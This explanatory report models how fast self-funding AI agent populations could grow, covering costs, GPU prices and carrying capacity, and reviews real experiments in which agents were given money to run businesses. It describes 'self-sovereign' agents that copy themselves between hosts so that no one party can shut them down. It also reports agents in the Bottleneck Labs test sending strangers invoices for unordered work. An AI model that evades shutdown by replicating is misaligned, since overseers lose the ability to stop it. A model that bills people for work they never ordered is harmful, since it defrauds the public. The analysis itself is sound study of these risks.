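# Growth rates and carrying capacity of self-funding AI agent populations

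## What is a self-funding AI agent population?

A self-funding AI agent is a computer program, built around an AI model, that pays for its own computing with the money it earns. If it earns more than it spends, it can use the surplus to start more agents, which can do the same. A group of agents that keeps going this way is a self-funding population. As with an animal population, we can ask how fast it grows and how many members its environment can support. The agents' environment is the markets where they earn money, and they depend on money from other people as animals depend on food.

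The idea appeared in fiction before it appeared in research. Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) give the fullest technical account so far in *Self-Sovereign Agent*. They argue that such agents are possible in the near term but concede that no complete example exists yet.

### What an agent is and what it pays for

A language model takes in text and returns text. It becomes an agent when a developer connects it to tools and runs it in a loop, in which the model plans a step, a tool carries it out, and the result goes back to the model so it can plan the next one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of research on general-purpose AI, lists memory, a computer interface and web browsers among these tools. Developers call the code that connects the tools to the model "scaffolding". An agent with these tools can look for freelance work on a website, write a program and send it to the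 client.

Every turn of the loop costs money. Companies that sell access to models charge by the token, a fragment of text roughly the length of a short word, and count both input and output. An agent that reads long web pages or repeats a failed attempt runs up a bill whether or not anyone pays for the result. Servers, paid tools and payment fees add to the cost. *ClawCoin* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) treats the model bill as the deciding cost, since an agent with no paid-up tokens is offline. Li, Zhang and colleagues are promoting a new cryptocurrency that tracks the price of model use, but they are right that the same dollar balance buys more or less computing as prices move, so an agent's running cost depends partly on its suppliers' prices.

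An online essay about self-sustaining agents illustrates the arithmetic with a coding agent called Agent A. Its creator gives it $50 and has no further involvement. Agent A wins a $40 job to build a web page with a sign-up form, spends $30 on model time, and ends with $60. Its instructions include a rule to start a second agent and give it $50 once its own balance passes $150. The essay presents the story as an illustration, not a prediction, and the numbers are rough. Agent A has $200 two days later after "a few" jobs, but at $10 of profit per job it would need fourteen more. The calculation also omits server costs and platform fees. One unpaid job loses $30, the profit from three paid jobs, so the agent would make no profit if one job in four went unpaid.

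Agent A rents its model by sending text to a company's servers and paying by the token. Other agents run their own copy of a model and have different costs. *Personality Self-Replicators*, an essay on open-source agents such as OpenClaw, argues that renting makes copying easy, because an agent needs to copy only a few text files to reproduce. But a renting agent depends on outside services, any of which can close its account. Its bill depends on how much it uses the model, so it costs little when idle.

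An agent that runs its own copy of a model needs the model's weights (the files of numbers that make up a trained model) and a machine powerful enough to run them. Stealing the weights of a leading commercial model is hard, but some developers publish theirs for anyone to download. The machine is the larger obstacle, because its rent is due every hour, even when it is idle. If the machine costs $48 a day, a single agent that earns $25 a day can't afford it, but ten agents could share it for $4.80 each, provided it is fast enough to serve all ten. Running its own model therefore raises the cost of a group's first agent and lowers the cost of the next few, until the machine is full and the group needs another.

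### How software can hold money

Banks check their customers' identity, and an AI agent has no identity documents. Agents usually get around this by using a cryptocurrency wallet. Whoever holds the wallet's cryptographic key, a long secret number, controls it, and software can store a key and sign payments with it as well as a person can. Qu and colleagues list OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many models, among the sellers that already accept cryptocurrency, and note that some cloud companies have begun to accept it for servers. An agent can then take payment from customers and pay its suppliers without a bank account.

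Payment companies are also building systems that let software make purchases. The best known is x402, a protocol that Coinbase started and named after "402 Payment Required", a web status code that went almost unused after the 1990s. When an agent makes an ordinary web request, the website can ask for payment and the agent can pay immediately. In July 2026 the Linux Foundation (2026), a nonprofit that hosts open-source projects, launched a body to run the protocol, with 40 members including Google, Mastercard and Visa. The protocol supports cards as well as stablecoins, cryptocurrencies whose issuers aim to hold their price at one dollar.

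The sums are still small. Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up*, using data from the analytics firm Artemis, reports that x402 handled about $15.0 million in 109.6 million transactions from its launch in May 2025 to 21 April 2026, excluding test payments and wash trades (payments that a party in effect makes to itself). Visa describes the average payment as a fraction of a cent, but these totals give an average of nearly 14 cents. They also come to a little over $40,000 a day, which would cover the running costs of about 2,000 agents at $20 a day each, though some unknown part of it is agents spending their owners' money.

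An agent with a wallet is self-funding only if it also earns the money it spends. *Internalising the Identity Primitive* (2026) describes an agent on a public blockchain that spends money but does not earn it. In every cycle of operation, the blockchain program deducts a charge from the agent's account, and it rejects the cycle if the balance is below a set floor. The paper describes an agent that also earns its keep as "not yet realised", so somebody has to top up the account. An agent that runs on a human sponsor's money is subsidised, even if the rest of its machinery looks independent.

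### Self-sovereign agents

Qu and colleagues, at the National University of Singapore and UC Berkeley, define a self-sovereign agent as a persistent AI system that sustains its own operation by acquiring and allocating resources, and that plans and acts through digital interfaces without ongoing human involvement. They break this into four properties. The agent works without live supervision. It obtains and spends its own money or computing credit, with no fixed sponsor. It can move or copy itself between hosts, so no single party can easily shut it down. It can change its own strategies and tools when conditions change. Self-funding is the second of these properties.

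They then describe four levels leading up to this. At Level 1 the agent uses tools and carries out long tasks, but a sponsor supplies the accounts, computing and means of payment, and can stop the process. At Level 2 the agent controls its own funds and covers its own costs, but it still relies on one host or on one account tied to somebody's identity, and whoever closes that account stops the agent no matter how much money it has. A Level 3 agent can avoid this by buying a new server, transferring its keys, instructions and memory, and resuming there, so that a line of copies outlasts any one of them. A Level 4 agent also revises its own strategies and code, tests the revisions and puts them into use. Self-funding begins at Level 2, and a growing population needs the copying of Level 3. Level 4 matters over longer periods, because platforms change their rules and profitable opportunities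 disappear.

The test for Level 2 is the break-even condition:

E[R] ≥ C_inf + C_tool + C_cloud + C_tx + C_retry

R is the agent's revenue over a chosen period, such as a day or a week, and E[R] is its expected value, the average over many such periods. The terms on the right are the costs over the same period: C_inf for running the model, C_tool for outside tools and services, C_cloud for servers and storage, C_tx for transaction fees, and C_retry for computing wasted on failures and repeats.

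The break-even condition concerns averages, but an agent runs on its current balance. Li and colleagues calculate tomorrow's balance as today's balance plus revenue minus operating cost. *AI Agent Economics* (2026), which studies groups of agents in simulated worlds, adds the rule that an agent drops out when its balance reaches zero. An agent that breaks even on average can therefore drop out after a bad week, before a good week makes up the loss, so a new agent needs an opening reserve. In that paper's accounts, payments between agents cancel out. Agents can rescue each other, but the group as a whole survives only on money from outside.

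For Level 3 the paper gives a race between two rates:

λ_spawn > λ_takedown

A self-funding AI agent population continues as long as new working copies come online faster than old ones stop, whether because platforms, hosts or authorities take them down or because they go bankrupt or break. Starting a copy costs money, so a population that only breaks even can't start new ones once its savings are gone, however good it is at copying itself. Whether new copies can keep outpacing losses therefore depends on how far revenue exceeds cost.

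Qu and colleagues consider the objection that agents may never earn enough to support themselves. They accept it for the near term, but argue that an agent can get by on a narrow kind of task or an occasional profitable period. This shows how one such agent could exist, but it is a weaker argument for a population, because a narrow line of work fills up quickly.

### What counts as one agent

AI agents are harder to count than animals, partly because the word "agent" covers several things. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine a householder who accepts an AI assistant's offer to speed up a slow internet connection. The assistant starts seventeen copies of itself, consults a rival company's model, and sends out a cluster of cheaper models to inspect the router. It is not obvious whether that makes one agent, eighteen, or more. According to *AI Identity* (2026), a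 model is the trained file, while an agent is a particular set-up of that model with its own instructions and tool permissions, and one such set-up may run as thousands of simultaneous instances.

Arbel and colleagues identify an agent by the resources it controls. They propose the "A-corp", a company that humans own and AI systems run, which would hold money and computing power in its own name. They expect that badly run A-corps would run out of both and "die", and that each survivor would behave like a single agent with coherent aims. Because they write about legal liability, they need agents to have stable goals as well as budgets, but a budget is enough for measuring a population. Here, one agent is one running AI system that has its own budget and can earn, spend and help start other agents. A copy that has its own money and can go bankrupt by itself counts as a new agent, while seventeen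 helpers that draw on one wallet are part of a single agent's running costs.

Growth also depends on who holds the wallets. Qu and colleagues describe three arrangements. In the first, each copy keeps its own wallet and all its revenue. In the second, all copies share one wallet set up by the developer, who can stop them all by withdrawing the funds. These copies count as separate agents only if each has its own allotment. In the third, each copy keeps a private wallet but pays part of its surplus above some threshold into a wallet it shares with the developer, as a kind of tax. Qu and colleagues expect the second and third arrangements to appear earlier because developers profit from them. If so, early populations will not spend their whole surplus on new agents.

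### The illustrative agent

The remaining terms are easier to explain with a hypothetical agent that costs $20 a day to run, earns $25 a day, and costs $300 to set up.

| Term | Meaning | Illustrative agent |
|---|---|---|
| Running cost (c) | daily spending on model use, servers, tools and fees | $20 |
| Revenue (r) | daily earnings | $25 |
| Surplus | revenue minus running cost | $5 |
| Margin | surplus divided by revenue | 20% |
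| Start-up cost (K) | money needed to set up one new agent, with its opening reserve | $300 |
| Payback period | time for the surplus to repay the start-up cost | 60 days |

The cost figure has some support. Qu and colleagues cite the AI company MiniMax, which reports that its M2.5 model can run for about a dollar an hour under certain configurations, or $24 for a full day. The revenue figure has no support and was chosen to give a modest profit and simple arithmetic.

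The loss rate (μ) is the share of agents that stop each day, whether through bankruptcy, bans, shutdown or failure. If 300 of these agents spend their whole surplus of $1,500 a day on new agents, they can create five a day. At a loss rate of 1% a day, three agents stop and the population grows by two. At 2%, six stop and the population shrinks by one, even though every agent still running makes a profit. It shrinks because an agent lasts only 50 days on average at that loss rate and earns a total surplus of $250, which is less than the $300 it cost to create. At 1%, an agent lasts 100 days on average and earns $500, which covers the $300 and leaves $200.

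The population grows when starts exceed losses, and the growth compounds because each new agent soon adds its own surplus. The doubling time, or how long the population takes to become twice as large, depends on the gap between starts and losses, so a small rise in the loss rate can lengthen it a great deal.

All of this assumes that each agent keeps earning $25 a day no matter how many others there are. Suppose instead that customers will pay agents a total of $2,500 a day for some kind of work. A hundred agents can earn $25 each. With 125 agents, each earns $20, which covers running costs but leaves nothing to replace agents that stop. The population settles somewhere below 125, at the carrying capacity, where the surplus pays for just enough new agents to replace those that stop. The carrying capacity depends on capturable revenue (M), the money that all the agents together could take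 from a market. This can be far less than the market's total size. For example, a freelance site might pay out a million dollars a day but have only $2,500 of work that clients would accept from a machine.

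## How fast can a population grow by reinvesting its earnings?

While there are too few agents to crowd their market, an agent's earnings don't depend on how many others there are, so the population grows by a constant percentage each day, like compound interest. Five quantities determine that percentage: revenue, running cost, start-up cost, the share of earnings reinvested, and the rate at which agents stop.

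### The growth formula

Suppose a population has N agents. Each has a surplus of r − c dollars a day, so together they have N(r − c). They spend a share s of that on new agents at K dollars each, which starts s(r − c)N/K agents a day. On the same day, μN agents stop. The daily change in the population, written dN/dt, is the difference:

dN/dt = s(r − c)N/K − μN

Dividing by N gives the growth rate, which is the daily change as a share of the population:

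g = s(r − c)/K − μ

A population that starts with N₀ agents and grows at a constant rate g per day has N₀ × e^(gt) agents after t days, where e is about 2.718. It doubles when e^(gt) equals 2, which takes ln 2 / g days, or about 0.693 / g.

If the illustrative agents each spend their whole $5 daily surplus (s = 1) on new agents at $300 each and none of them stop, the population grows by 5/300, or 1.67%, a day and doubles in about 42 days. The table varies the surplus and keeps the cost of a new agent at $300.

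| Daily surplus | Payback period | Doubling time, no losses | Doubling time, 1% lost a day | One agent after a year, no losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 300 days | 208 days | shrinks | 3 agents |
| $5 | 60 days | 42 days | 104 days | about 440 agents |
| $20 | 15 days | 10 days | 12 days | 37 billion agents |

The last figure is more than four agents for every living person, so the formula can describe only early growth, before the agents crowd their market.

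An agent takes 60 days to earn back its cost, but the population doubles in 42 days because agents pool their surpluses. A lone agent needs 60 days to buy a second one. Two agents that pool their surpluses can buy a third after 30 more days, three can buy a fourth after another 20, and so on. The first doubling takes 60 days, the second 50 and the third about 46, and the doubling time approaches 42 days as the population grows. If each agent saves in its own wallet, the population doubles every 60 days. Of the wallet arrangements that Qu and colleagues describe, the shared wallet therefore allows faster growth than independent wallets.

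The daily loss rate subtracts directly from the daily growth rate. If 1% of the agents stop each day, growth falls from 1.67% to 0.67% a day and the doubling time rises from 42 days to 104. If 1.67% stop each day, the population no longer grows. A loss of 1% a day removes 97% of any starting group within a year.

The reinvested share, s, affects growth in the same way. If a developer keeps half of the surplus, s falls to 0.5 and new agents start at a rate of 0.83% a day. That is less than the 1% that stop each day, so the population shrinks.

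### Renting a computer or buying one

A start-up cost of $300 suits an agent that rents everything. An agent that owns its hardware needs at least one graphics processing unit (GPU), the chip that runs most large AI models. Spheron's *NVIDIA H100 GPU Price 2026* (2026) listed Nvidia's H100, a common choice, at $25,000 to $35,000 in July, not including a server. GMI Cloud's *2026 Cost of Renting or Buying NVIDIA H100 GPUs for Data Centers* (2026) gave $25,000 to $40,000 in April. Both companies rent out GPUs and gain if buying looks expensive, but their ranges are similar.

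Suppose a machine costs $30,000 and brings in $60 a day after expenses. It pays for itself in 500 days, so a population of such machines that reinvests everything grows by 0.2% a day and doubles in about 347 days. A population of renters with the same daily surplus but a start-up cost of $300 would double in about three and a half days. The hundredfold difference in speed comes entirely from the start-up cost, K.

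The $60 is an assumption, but rental prices offer a check on it. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gave an H100 rent of $2.95 an hour on 28 November. An owner who rented the card out all day would take in about $71, before paying for electricity, hosting and the rest of the server. So $60 is near the top of what the card could earn from rent alone, and an agent would have to sell its own work to earn more.

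Machines also wear out. If one lasts four years, or 1,460 days, the simplest approach is to subtract a constant loss rate of 1/1,460 a day, which raises the doubling time from 347 days to about 527. With a constant rate, every machine has the same chance of failing each day, so some fail in their first month. If every machine instead ran for exactly four years and then stopped, the population would double in about 371 days, because few machines in a growing population are old enough to fail. The true doubling time is probably between 371 and 527 days.

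Recent GPU rental prices have favored owners. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reported an analysis by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, based on Ornn Data figures, that compared 2026 rents with what GPUs would earn if they lost value evenly over six years. Every GPU model in the analysis rented for 9% to 143% more than that. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) adds that higher rents lengthen a GPU's useful life, since an old chip stays worth running for longer. The research firm SemiAnalysis sells rental-price data and helps to arrange rentals, and Andreessen Horowitz invests in technology companies, so neither is disinterested.

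Even so, a population with room to expand should rent. Buying an H100 for $30,000 saves at most $71 a day in rent, a return of 0.24% a day before wear and electricity. The same money spent on rented agents at $300 each returns 1.67% a day, or 0.67% after daily losses of 1%. Buying makes sense once the market is nearly full and new agents no longer bring in much. GMI Cloud's rule of thumb is that buying becomes worthwhile above 10,000 GPU-hours a month sustained for several years, or about 14 cards running day and night.

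### The wait before a new agent earns

The formula assumes that an agent earns from its first day. A real one needs time to open accounts, find customers and wait for payment. If the wait is 14 days, the money for today's new agents comes only from agents that were already running two weeks ago. In a growing population that is a smaller number than today's, by a factor of e^(−14g). Without losses, the growth rate then solves

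g = (surplus/K) × e^(−14g)

The unknown g appears on both sides of the equation, so solving for it takes trial and error. With a $20 surplus, g falls from 6.67% to about 3.9% a day, and the doubling time rises from 10 days to about 18. The doubling time rises from 42 days to 50 with a $5 surplus, and from 208 to 217 with a $1 surplus. The fixed two-week wait slows the fastest-growing populations most because it is longest relative to their doubling time.

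The wait before new agents start earning slows growth more when some agents stop running. At a loss rate of 1% a day, 13% of new agents stop before they have earned anything. With the wait, the $5 population takes about 185 days to double, compared with 104 days with the same losses and no wait.

New agents also spend money before they find their first customer. Two weeks without income at $20 a day uses $280, nearly the whole $300 start-up cost. If the agent still needs its opening reserve afterwards, K is $580. Without losses, the $20 population then doubles in 28 days and the $5 population in about 90. With losses of 1% a day, the $5 population shrinks, even though its agents make a steady 20% margin once they have customers.

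Buyers wait much longer. GMI Cloud puts the time between ordering and receiving H100 hardware at 6 to 12 months. If the buyer pays when ordering, the 347-day doubling time rises to about 457 days with a six-month wait and about 549 days with a one-year wait. These figures don't account for machines wearing out.

### What computing cost in late 2026

The illustrative running cost of $20 a day has to cover everything, but a dedicated modern GPU alone costs several times that. Exact prices are hard to establish. On 28 November, EconoTimes reported a price of $10.85 an hour for Nvidia's newer B300, without naming the index behind the figure. The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand*, a Bloomberg story from the same month, gave $7.19 for the same chip, using an index from the start-up Liquid Compute. That was 58% above the $4.55 of a year earlier but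 7% below the level at the end of October, after the United States tightened its controls on Chinese access to advanced chips and Asian data centres looked for American customers.

The sources disagree partly because they count different things. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that in mid-October an index of actual H100 transactions stood at $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised price was $3.53. S&P Global Energy, which began publishing daily GPU price assessments in December, says that prices differ by chip generation, provider, type of service and contract. A small agent without a sales contact probably pays closer to the advertised price.

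At the bottom of the market, the price tracker *Cloud GPU Rental Live $/GB VRAM-hr & $/GPU-hr Index (Spot & On-Demand)* listed an AMD MI300X, a chip with 192 gigabytes of memory, at $0.50 an hour on 3 December. The listing was for "community cloud" service, which is cheaper than an ordinary data-centre rental. The tracker earns commissions from the sellers it lists.

| Computing | Price per hour | Cost for 24 hours | How long $300 lasts |
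|---|---|---|---|
| MI300X, cheapest listing | $0.50 | $12 | 25 days |
| MiniMax M2.5 model, company's figure | about $1 | $24 | 12.5 days |
| H100, transactions, October | $2.74 | $66 | 4.6 days |
| H100, advertised median, October | $3.53 | $85 | 3.5 days |
| B300, Liquid Compute index, November | $7.19 | $173 | 1.7 days |
| B300, EconoTimes figure, November | $10.85 | $260 | 1.2 days |

An agent that earns $25 a day can't rent an H100 by itself, because at EconoTimes' $2.95 an hour the card costs $70.80 a day. Before other costs, three agents sharing the card would each pay $23.60 and keep $1.40, and four would each pay $17.70 and keep $7.30 if the card could serve that many.

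Rent increases can also erase a thin margin within months. SemiAnalysis found that the price of an H100 on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. At the October price, two agents sharing a card would each pay $20.40 a day and keep $4.60 of the $25 they earn, enough to double in about 45 days. At the March price, with the same earnings, each would pay $28.20 and lose $3.20 a day until it went bankrupt.

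For agents that buy model use by the token, the evidence is thinner. SemiAnalysis reported that its staff paid around $5 per million tokens on average over a week in which they used billions of tokens. At that price, an agent with $20 a day could buy 4 million tokens, enough for 80 turns of its loop if each turn handles 50,000 tokens of instructions, web pages and earlier steps. The same money buys more turns with a cheaper model. At MiniMax's price of $1 an hour, an agent that runs all day keeps $1 of the $25 it earns. This gives the 208-day doubling time in the first table, and the population would shrink at any loss rate above 0.33% a day. An agent could keep more by running for only part of the day, if it could earn the same $25 in fewer hours.

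### Does a completed task still get cheaper?

Customers pay for finished jobs, so the cost that matters to an agent is the cost of a finished job:

cost per completed task = price per token × tokens per attempt ÷ chance of success

A lower token price reduces the cost of a completed task only if changes in token use and success rate don't offset it. If the token price halves while agents adopt more elaborate methods that use three times as many tokens per attempt, and the success rate rises from 50% to 75%, the cost of a completed task does not change.

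Qu and colleagues describe two trends with opposite effects on the cost of running agents. Model prices are falling quickly, as with MiniMax, but agent frameworks such as OpenClaw use so many tokens that they can be very expensive to run. Qu and colleagues don't say which effect is larger, and they point out that no comprehensive benchmark measures an agent's revenue and costs together.

The case that costs will fall rests on the long record of computation getting cheaper. *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) cited a halving of its price roughly every 2.5 years and suggested that hardware could become ten to a hundred times more cost-effective over 10 to 20 years. But SemiAnalysis, writing during the shortage of early 2026, expected hardware rents to keep rising, partly because systems of many cooperating agents had sharply increased demand for tokens. Its staff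 argued that AI tools return five to ten times their cost, so buyers would accept much higher prices before cutting back.

That last argument concerns companies that use AI in their own business. If a company saves $100 of staff time with $10 of tokens, it can afford to pay $20 for the same tokens. A self-funding agent has to sell its work, and competition from other agents can push the price of that work down towards the cost of producing it. High returns for companies that buy computing may therefore hurt the agents, which must bid for the same chips without sharing in the savings.

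The two forecasts can also both be right. A rental price covers an hour on one particular chip, and newer chips do more work in an hour, so tokens can get cheaper while GPU-hours get more expensive. SemiAnalysis itself describes Nvidia's Blackwell generation as having a much lower cost of computing than the previous one, even while rents for both were climbing. S&P Global Energy's new assessments quote prices both per GPU-hour and per million output tokens, which will make the difference easier to track, though neither unit accounts for failed attempts.

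Failures matter more on longer jobs. If an agent faces the same risk of a fatal mistake in every hour and finishes half of its one-hour jobs, it will finish one in eight of its three-hour jobs. If failed attempts run to the end, each completed one-hour job takes two hours of computing on average, and each completed three-hour job takes 24. The computing bill rises twelvefold, while the pay might triple. The increase in computing is smaller if the risk falls during a job, as it would for an agent that learned from the early stages. Either way, an agent that moved on to longer jobs could lose its profit even if its token price fell.

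### Growth models of digital workers

Economists ask a similar question about whole economies. Erdil and Besiroglu, of the research institute Epoch AI, wanted to know whether AI that can replace human workers would raise economic growth to 30% a year or more, which they call explosive growth. One of their models treats digital workers as a kind of capital that investment can increase:

dL/dt = s × f × Y/c̄ − δL

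L is the number of workers, Y is the economy's yearly output, s is the share of output saved, f is the share of savings that goes into AI, c̄ is the cost of one AI worker, and δ is the share of workers lost each year to wear. Like the formula for agents, this formula adds the workers that new money buys and subtracts those that drop out, with c̄ in place of K and δ in place of μ. But here s is a share of the economy's whole output, while an agent population can invest only what is left after its running costs. The paper describes c̄ in one place as the cost of building an AI worker and in another as the cost of running one, but a self-funding agent has to pay both.

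To estimate c̄, Erdil and Besiroglu take a published guess that the human brain does the equivalent of about 10^15 calculations a second and price that much computing at 2023 hardware costs, which gives about $15,000 per worker. Under their other assumptions, the yearly growth rate is about 1,262 × s × c̄^(−0.7). At a saving rate s of 20%, the economy grows 30% a year, right at their threshold, and doubles in about 2.3 years. If the brain does ten times as much computing, c̄ rises to $150,000 and growth falls to about 6%. They leave depreciation out of the main calculation, but note that if it were 30% a year, the economy would have to save 40% of its output to grow as fast.

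The illustrative agents double about twenty times faster than this economy. Some of the difference arises because workers in the economic model need machines and buildings as well as computing, and these become scarcer per worker as digital workers multiply. The paper's numbers imply that output per worker falls from about $111,000 a year, the American figure for 2019, to about $32,000 on the long-run path. The agent formula has no such effect until the agents' market begins to fill.

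The rest comes from who pays for the hardware. An economy that wants more digital workers has to build more chips, and c̄ includes that expense. A rented agent's $300 covers none of it, because the owner has already paid $30,000 for the GPU and rents it out by the hour. This works as long as the agents use a small part of the computing for rent. A population large enough to need new data centres would have to pay enough for owners to build them, and its growth would slow towards that of the machine buyers.

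Erdil and Besiroglu say their calculation holds the price of computing fixed and leaves out the effect of demand on it. In 2026, demand from human users and companies alone raised computing rents enough that the two agents sharing an H100 would have been running at a loss.

Their treatment of delay agrees with the 14-day calculation. Instead of a fixed wait, they assume that investment adjusts gradually to the money available, at a speed η. Growth then runs at

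η × (−1 + √(1 + 4As/η)) / 2

where As is the rate at which the economy would grow if investment adjusted at once. If the adjustment time 1/η equals 1/As, growth falls to 0.618 of its undelayed rate. In the agent case with a $20 surplus, the payback period is 15 days and the wait is 14, so the two are nearly equal, and growth falls to 0.58 of its undelayed rate. The two models make different assumptions about how a delay works and arrive at about the same penalty. A wait much shorter than the payback period hardly matters, and a wait of similar length costs about 40% of the growth.

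The same paper's strongest argument for explosive growth relies on research that makes everyone more productive. In models with this kind of research, a larger workforce has more ideas, each worker then produces more, and the doubling time keeps getting shorter. The argument does not carry over easily to a population of agents doing freelance work, which would need something similar, such as tools that every agent could use once one of them had written them. Without that, the population can at best grow at a constant rate.

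### Which input matters most

For a given kind of agent, revenue affects the growth rate most. With all earnings reinvested and losses of 1% a day, a population of the illustrative agent doubles in 104 days. The next table shows the effect of changing one input at a time by 10% from that baseline.

| Input | 10% better | 10% worse |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue ($25) | 46 days | shrinks |
| Running cost ($20) | 52 days | no growth |
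| Start-up cost ($300) | 81 days | 135 days |
| Loss rate (1%) | 90 days | 122 days |
| Reinvested share (100%) | already at its limit | 139 days |

Revenue has this much influence because the surplus is the small difference between revenue and costs. With a 20% margin, a 10% rise in revenue raises the surplus by half. With a 5% margin, the same rise would triple the surplus, and a 10% fall would turn it into a loss. A thin-margin population can therefore switch between rapid growth and decline on price changes that would have little effect on a company with ordinary margins.

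Differences in growth rate between kinds of agent depend mostly on start-up cost, which varies far more than any other input. An agent that rents might start with $300, while one that buys needs $30,000 or more, and no plausible difference in margin would offset that hundredfold gap.

The $300 itself equals 15 days of running costs, which suggests another way to write the formula. If K is k days' worth of running costs, then

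g = s(r/c − 1)/k − μ

Growth now depends on the ratio of revenue to running cost, and on how many days of running cost it takes to start an agent. So if computing gets cheaper and customers pay proportionally less, the population grows as fast as before. A population of agents that each use a whole H100, at $71 a day, would still double in 42 days without losses if each agent began with enough money for 15 days and earned 25% more than it spent. Each would have to bring in about $89 a day, compared with $25 for the illustrative agent.

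A short doubling time requires a small k, but several costs tend to raise it. Many new agents will never find a paying customer. If only one in five does, each working agent costs $1,500, and the $5 population doubles in 208 days instead of 42. An agent with irregular income needs more than 15 days of reserve. Accounts on freelance sites take time to build a reputation, and a ban destroys both the account and its reputation.

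GPUs may also be hard to rent by the hour. SemiAnalysis reported in early 2026 that on-demand capacity had sold out for every type of GPU, and that most rentals by value are on contracts lasting months or years. A one-year contract for a single H100 at $2.35 an hour costs about $20,600, nearly 70 times the illustrative start-up cost. Agents that buy tokens don't need to sign such a contract, but they depend on a model company that has signed one and passes on the cost.

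## Have real AI agents paid their own way?

The illustrative agent's $25 a day is an assumption. Since 2025, companies and hobbyists have given real agents money and told them to make more, and several have published the results. None of the published results shows an agent that paid all its own costs for a full month. A few agents made sales, and one brought in $880 in a week, but most earned nothing.

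In nearly all of these attempts, a person paid the model bill, opened the accounts or did some of the selling, so even the agents that made money were subsidised.

### Two experiments with real bank accounts

The best cost figures come from Bottleneck Labs, a small company that gives AI agents bank accounts and computers and publishes what they do. *We Gave GPT 5.6 Sol a Real Business* describes a 24-hour run in which the company put an OpenAI model in charge of GutCheck, an iPhone app with 61 users. The agent had a Mac, an email address, $250 in a bank account and a $100 virtual card, with instructions to grow the business as much as possible. It finished the day with $250.50, 66 users and no new revenue.

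The agent made some useful changes to the app's code but could not sell the app. Bot detectors kept it from posting on Reddit and Product Hunt, and login errors kept it from buying ads from Apple and Meta. It changed the price six times and finally made the app free. It also paid $99.50 to a service that recruits app testers and set up the campaign to reward testers who bought the app, so its own money would have funded any resulting sales. Some of the problems came from the set-up. The bank's card service was broken, and the agent lost three hours when the browser used up the Mac's memory and the computer restarted.

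The agent's cash fell by $99.50, but Bottleneck Labs put the total loss at $447. The other $347.50 was presumably the cost of running the model, since the agent processed 320.7 million tokens of input that day.

Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes a later, larger experiment. The company gave seven leading models $300 each, along with a Mac, an email address and an account with the payment company Stripe, and told them to make as much money as they could in 72 hours. The seven agents sent 2,797 emails, attracted 11 genuine visitors and sold nothing. Their only income was $5 that one agent, running on xAI's Grok 4.5, paid itself.

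Two agents tried to collect money for work that nobody had ordered. After email services began to block its messages, the agent running on Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 sent strangers 50 invoices for code audits, totaling $12,350. The Grok agent sent another $81 in invoices. Bottleneck Labs stopped both agents and cancelled the invoices. If a few recipients had paid, the payments would have counted as revenue in the experiment, but payment companies reverse such charges and close the accounts that collect them.

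The seven agents used about $2,800 of model time and spent $360 on purchases. Each agent therefore cost about $150 per day, $133 for the model and $17 for everything else, which is seven and a half times the illustrative agent's $20. Most of the agents were idle most of the time, and one slept for more than 40 hours in a row, so an hour of actual work cost much more than the hourly average. The experimenters paid the model bills. If each agent had paid its own bill out of its $300, the average agent would have gone bankrupt in about two days, before the experiment ended.

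Three days is a short time to find a customer, but the lack of sales still limits how much these agents could have been earning. If each agent had the same chance of making one sale on any day, seven agents over three days had at most 21 chances. With a daily chance of 13%, all 21 would fail about one time in twenty, so a much higher chance would be hard to reconcile with the result. At 13%, the Qwen agent would earn an average of about $6.50 a day from its cheapest audit, priced at $49, or about $80 a day from its most expensive, priced at $599. Even the higher figure is far below the $150 that the agent cost.

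This calculation doesn't rule out better sales later. A three-day-old business has few visitors and no reputation, and the experiment was shorter than the two-week wait in the earlier growth calculations. But an agent that spends $150 a day needs $2,100 to last two weeks, seven times what these agents had.

### Cheaper agents run by individuals

Hobbyists spend much less. *I'm Giving 7 AI Coding Agents $100 Each to Build a Startup* describes Vermeulen's 12-week race, which began on 20 April 2026. Each agent used a different model and had $100 to build a business that made money. According to *Launch Day*, the agents ran on subscriptions costing $18 to about $27 a month, or 60 to 90 cents a day.

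In *AI Startup Race Week 1 Results*, Vermeulen counted $70 in spending and no revenue by the end of the first week. One agent had written 412 blog posts. *AI Startup Race Week 2 Results* listed seven finished products at the end of the second week. All of them could take payments, but none had any customers, even though a person was handling the marketing.

Because these agents cost so little, their two weeks without a sale are weaker evidence than Bottleneck Labs' three days. Seven agents running for 14 days made no sales in 98 agent-days, which is plausible if each agent's daily chance of a sale is anything up to about 3%. At $25 a sale, a 3% chance is worth 75 cents a day, about the daily cost of a subscription. So the early results don't rule out that such cheap agents would break even with time.

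Subscriptions can make an agent much cheaper to run. TimeToBuildBob's *The 105× Subscription Leverage* reports that a $200 subscription covered a month of heavy use by one coding agent, at about $7 a day. The same work at per-token prices would have cost 105 times as much, or about $700 a day. Model companies limit how much subscribers can use and can change those limits, so a population that relied on subscriptions could lose this discount.

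Other owners have published a month or more of figures:

- Mark, in *I Ran a Company with 11 AI Agents for 30 Days*, set a goal of 200 Australian dollars. The agents completed 896 tasks and built eight products, and earned nothing.
- *30 days building with Clawdbot* reports one sale of $47 in about 30 days, against overheads of $411 a month. The owner worked alongside the agent.
- Atlas, an agent that runs a small online business, made its first sale in its sixth week, for $49. Its model use cost $78 to $122 a month at first and $45 to $75 after a change that let it reuse stored text more cheaply.
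- Operation Talon's *Day 9* describes an agent with $200 and 90 days to build a business. It made its first sale within nine days.

Running Unattended's *A business with nobody at the desk* describes a stricter attempt, in which the agent may not send spam, post fake reviews or pose as a human. Its owner opened the accounts, gave it a prepaid card with $100 on it and set a target of $10,000 in 60 days. By the end of the second day the agent's website had had 24 visitors and no sales, but that is too early to judge a 60-day project. The budget was still $100 after several work sessions, so the owner must have been paying for the model separately. The agent also noted in its log that another AI-run business selling similar products had earned nothing in about 200 days. An agent with low costs and a patient owner can run for a long time without income, so an agent that is still running isn't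 necessarily paying its way.

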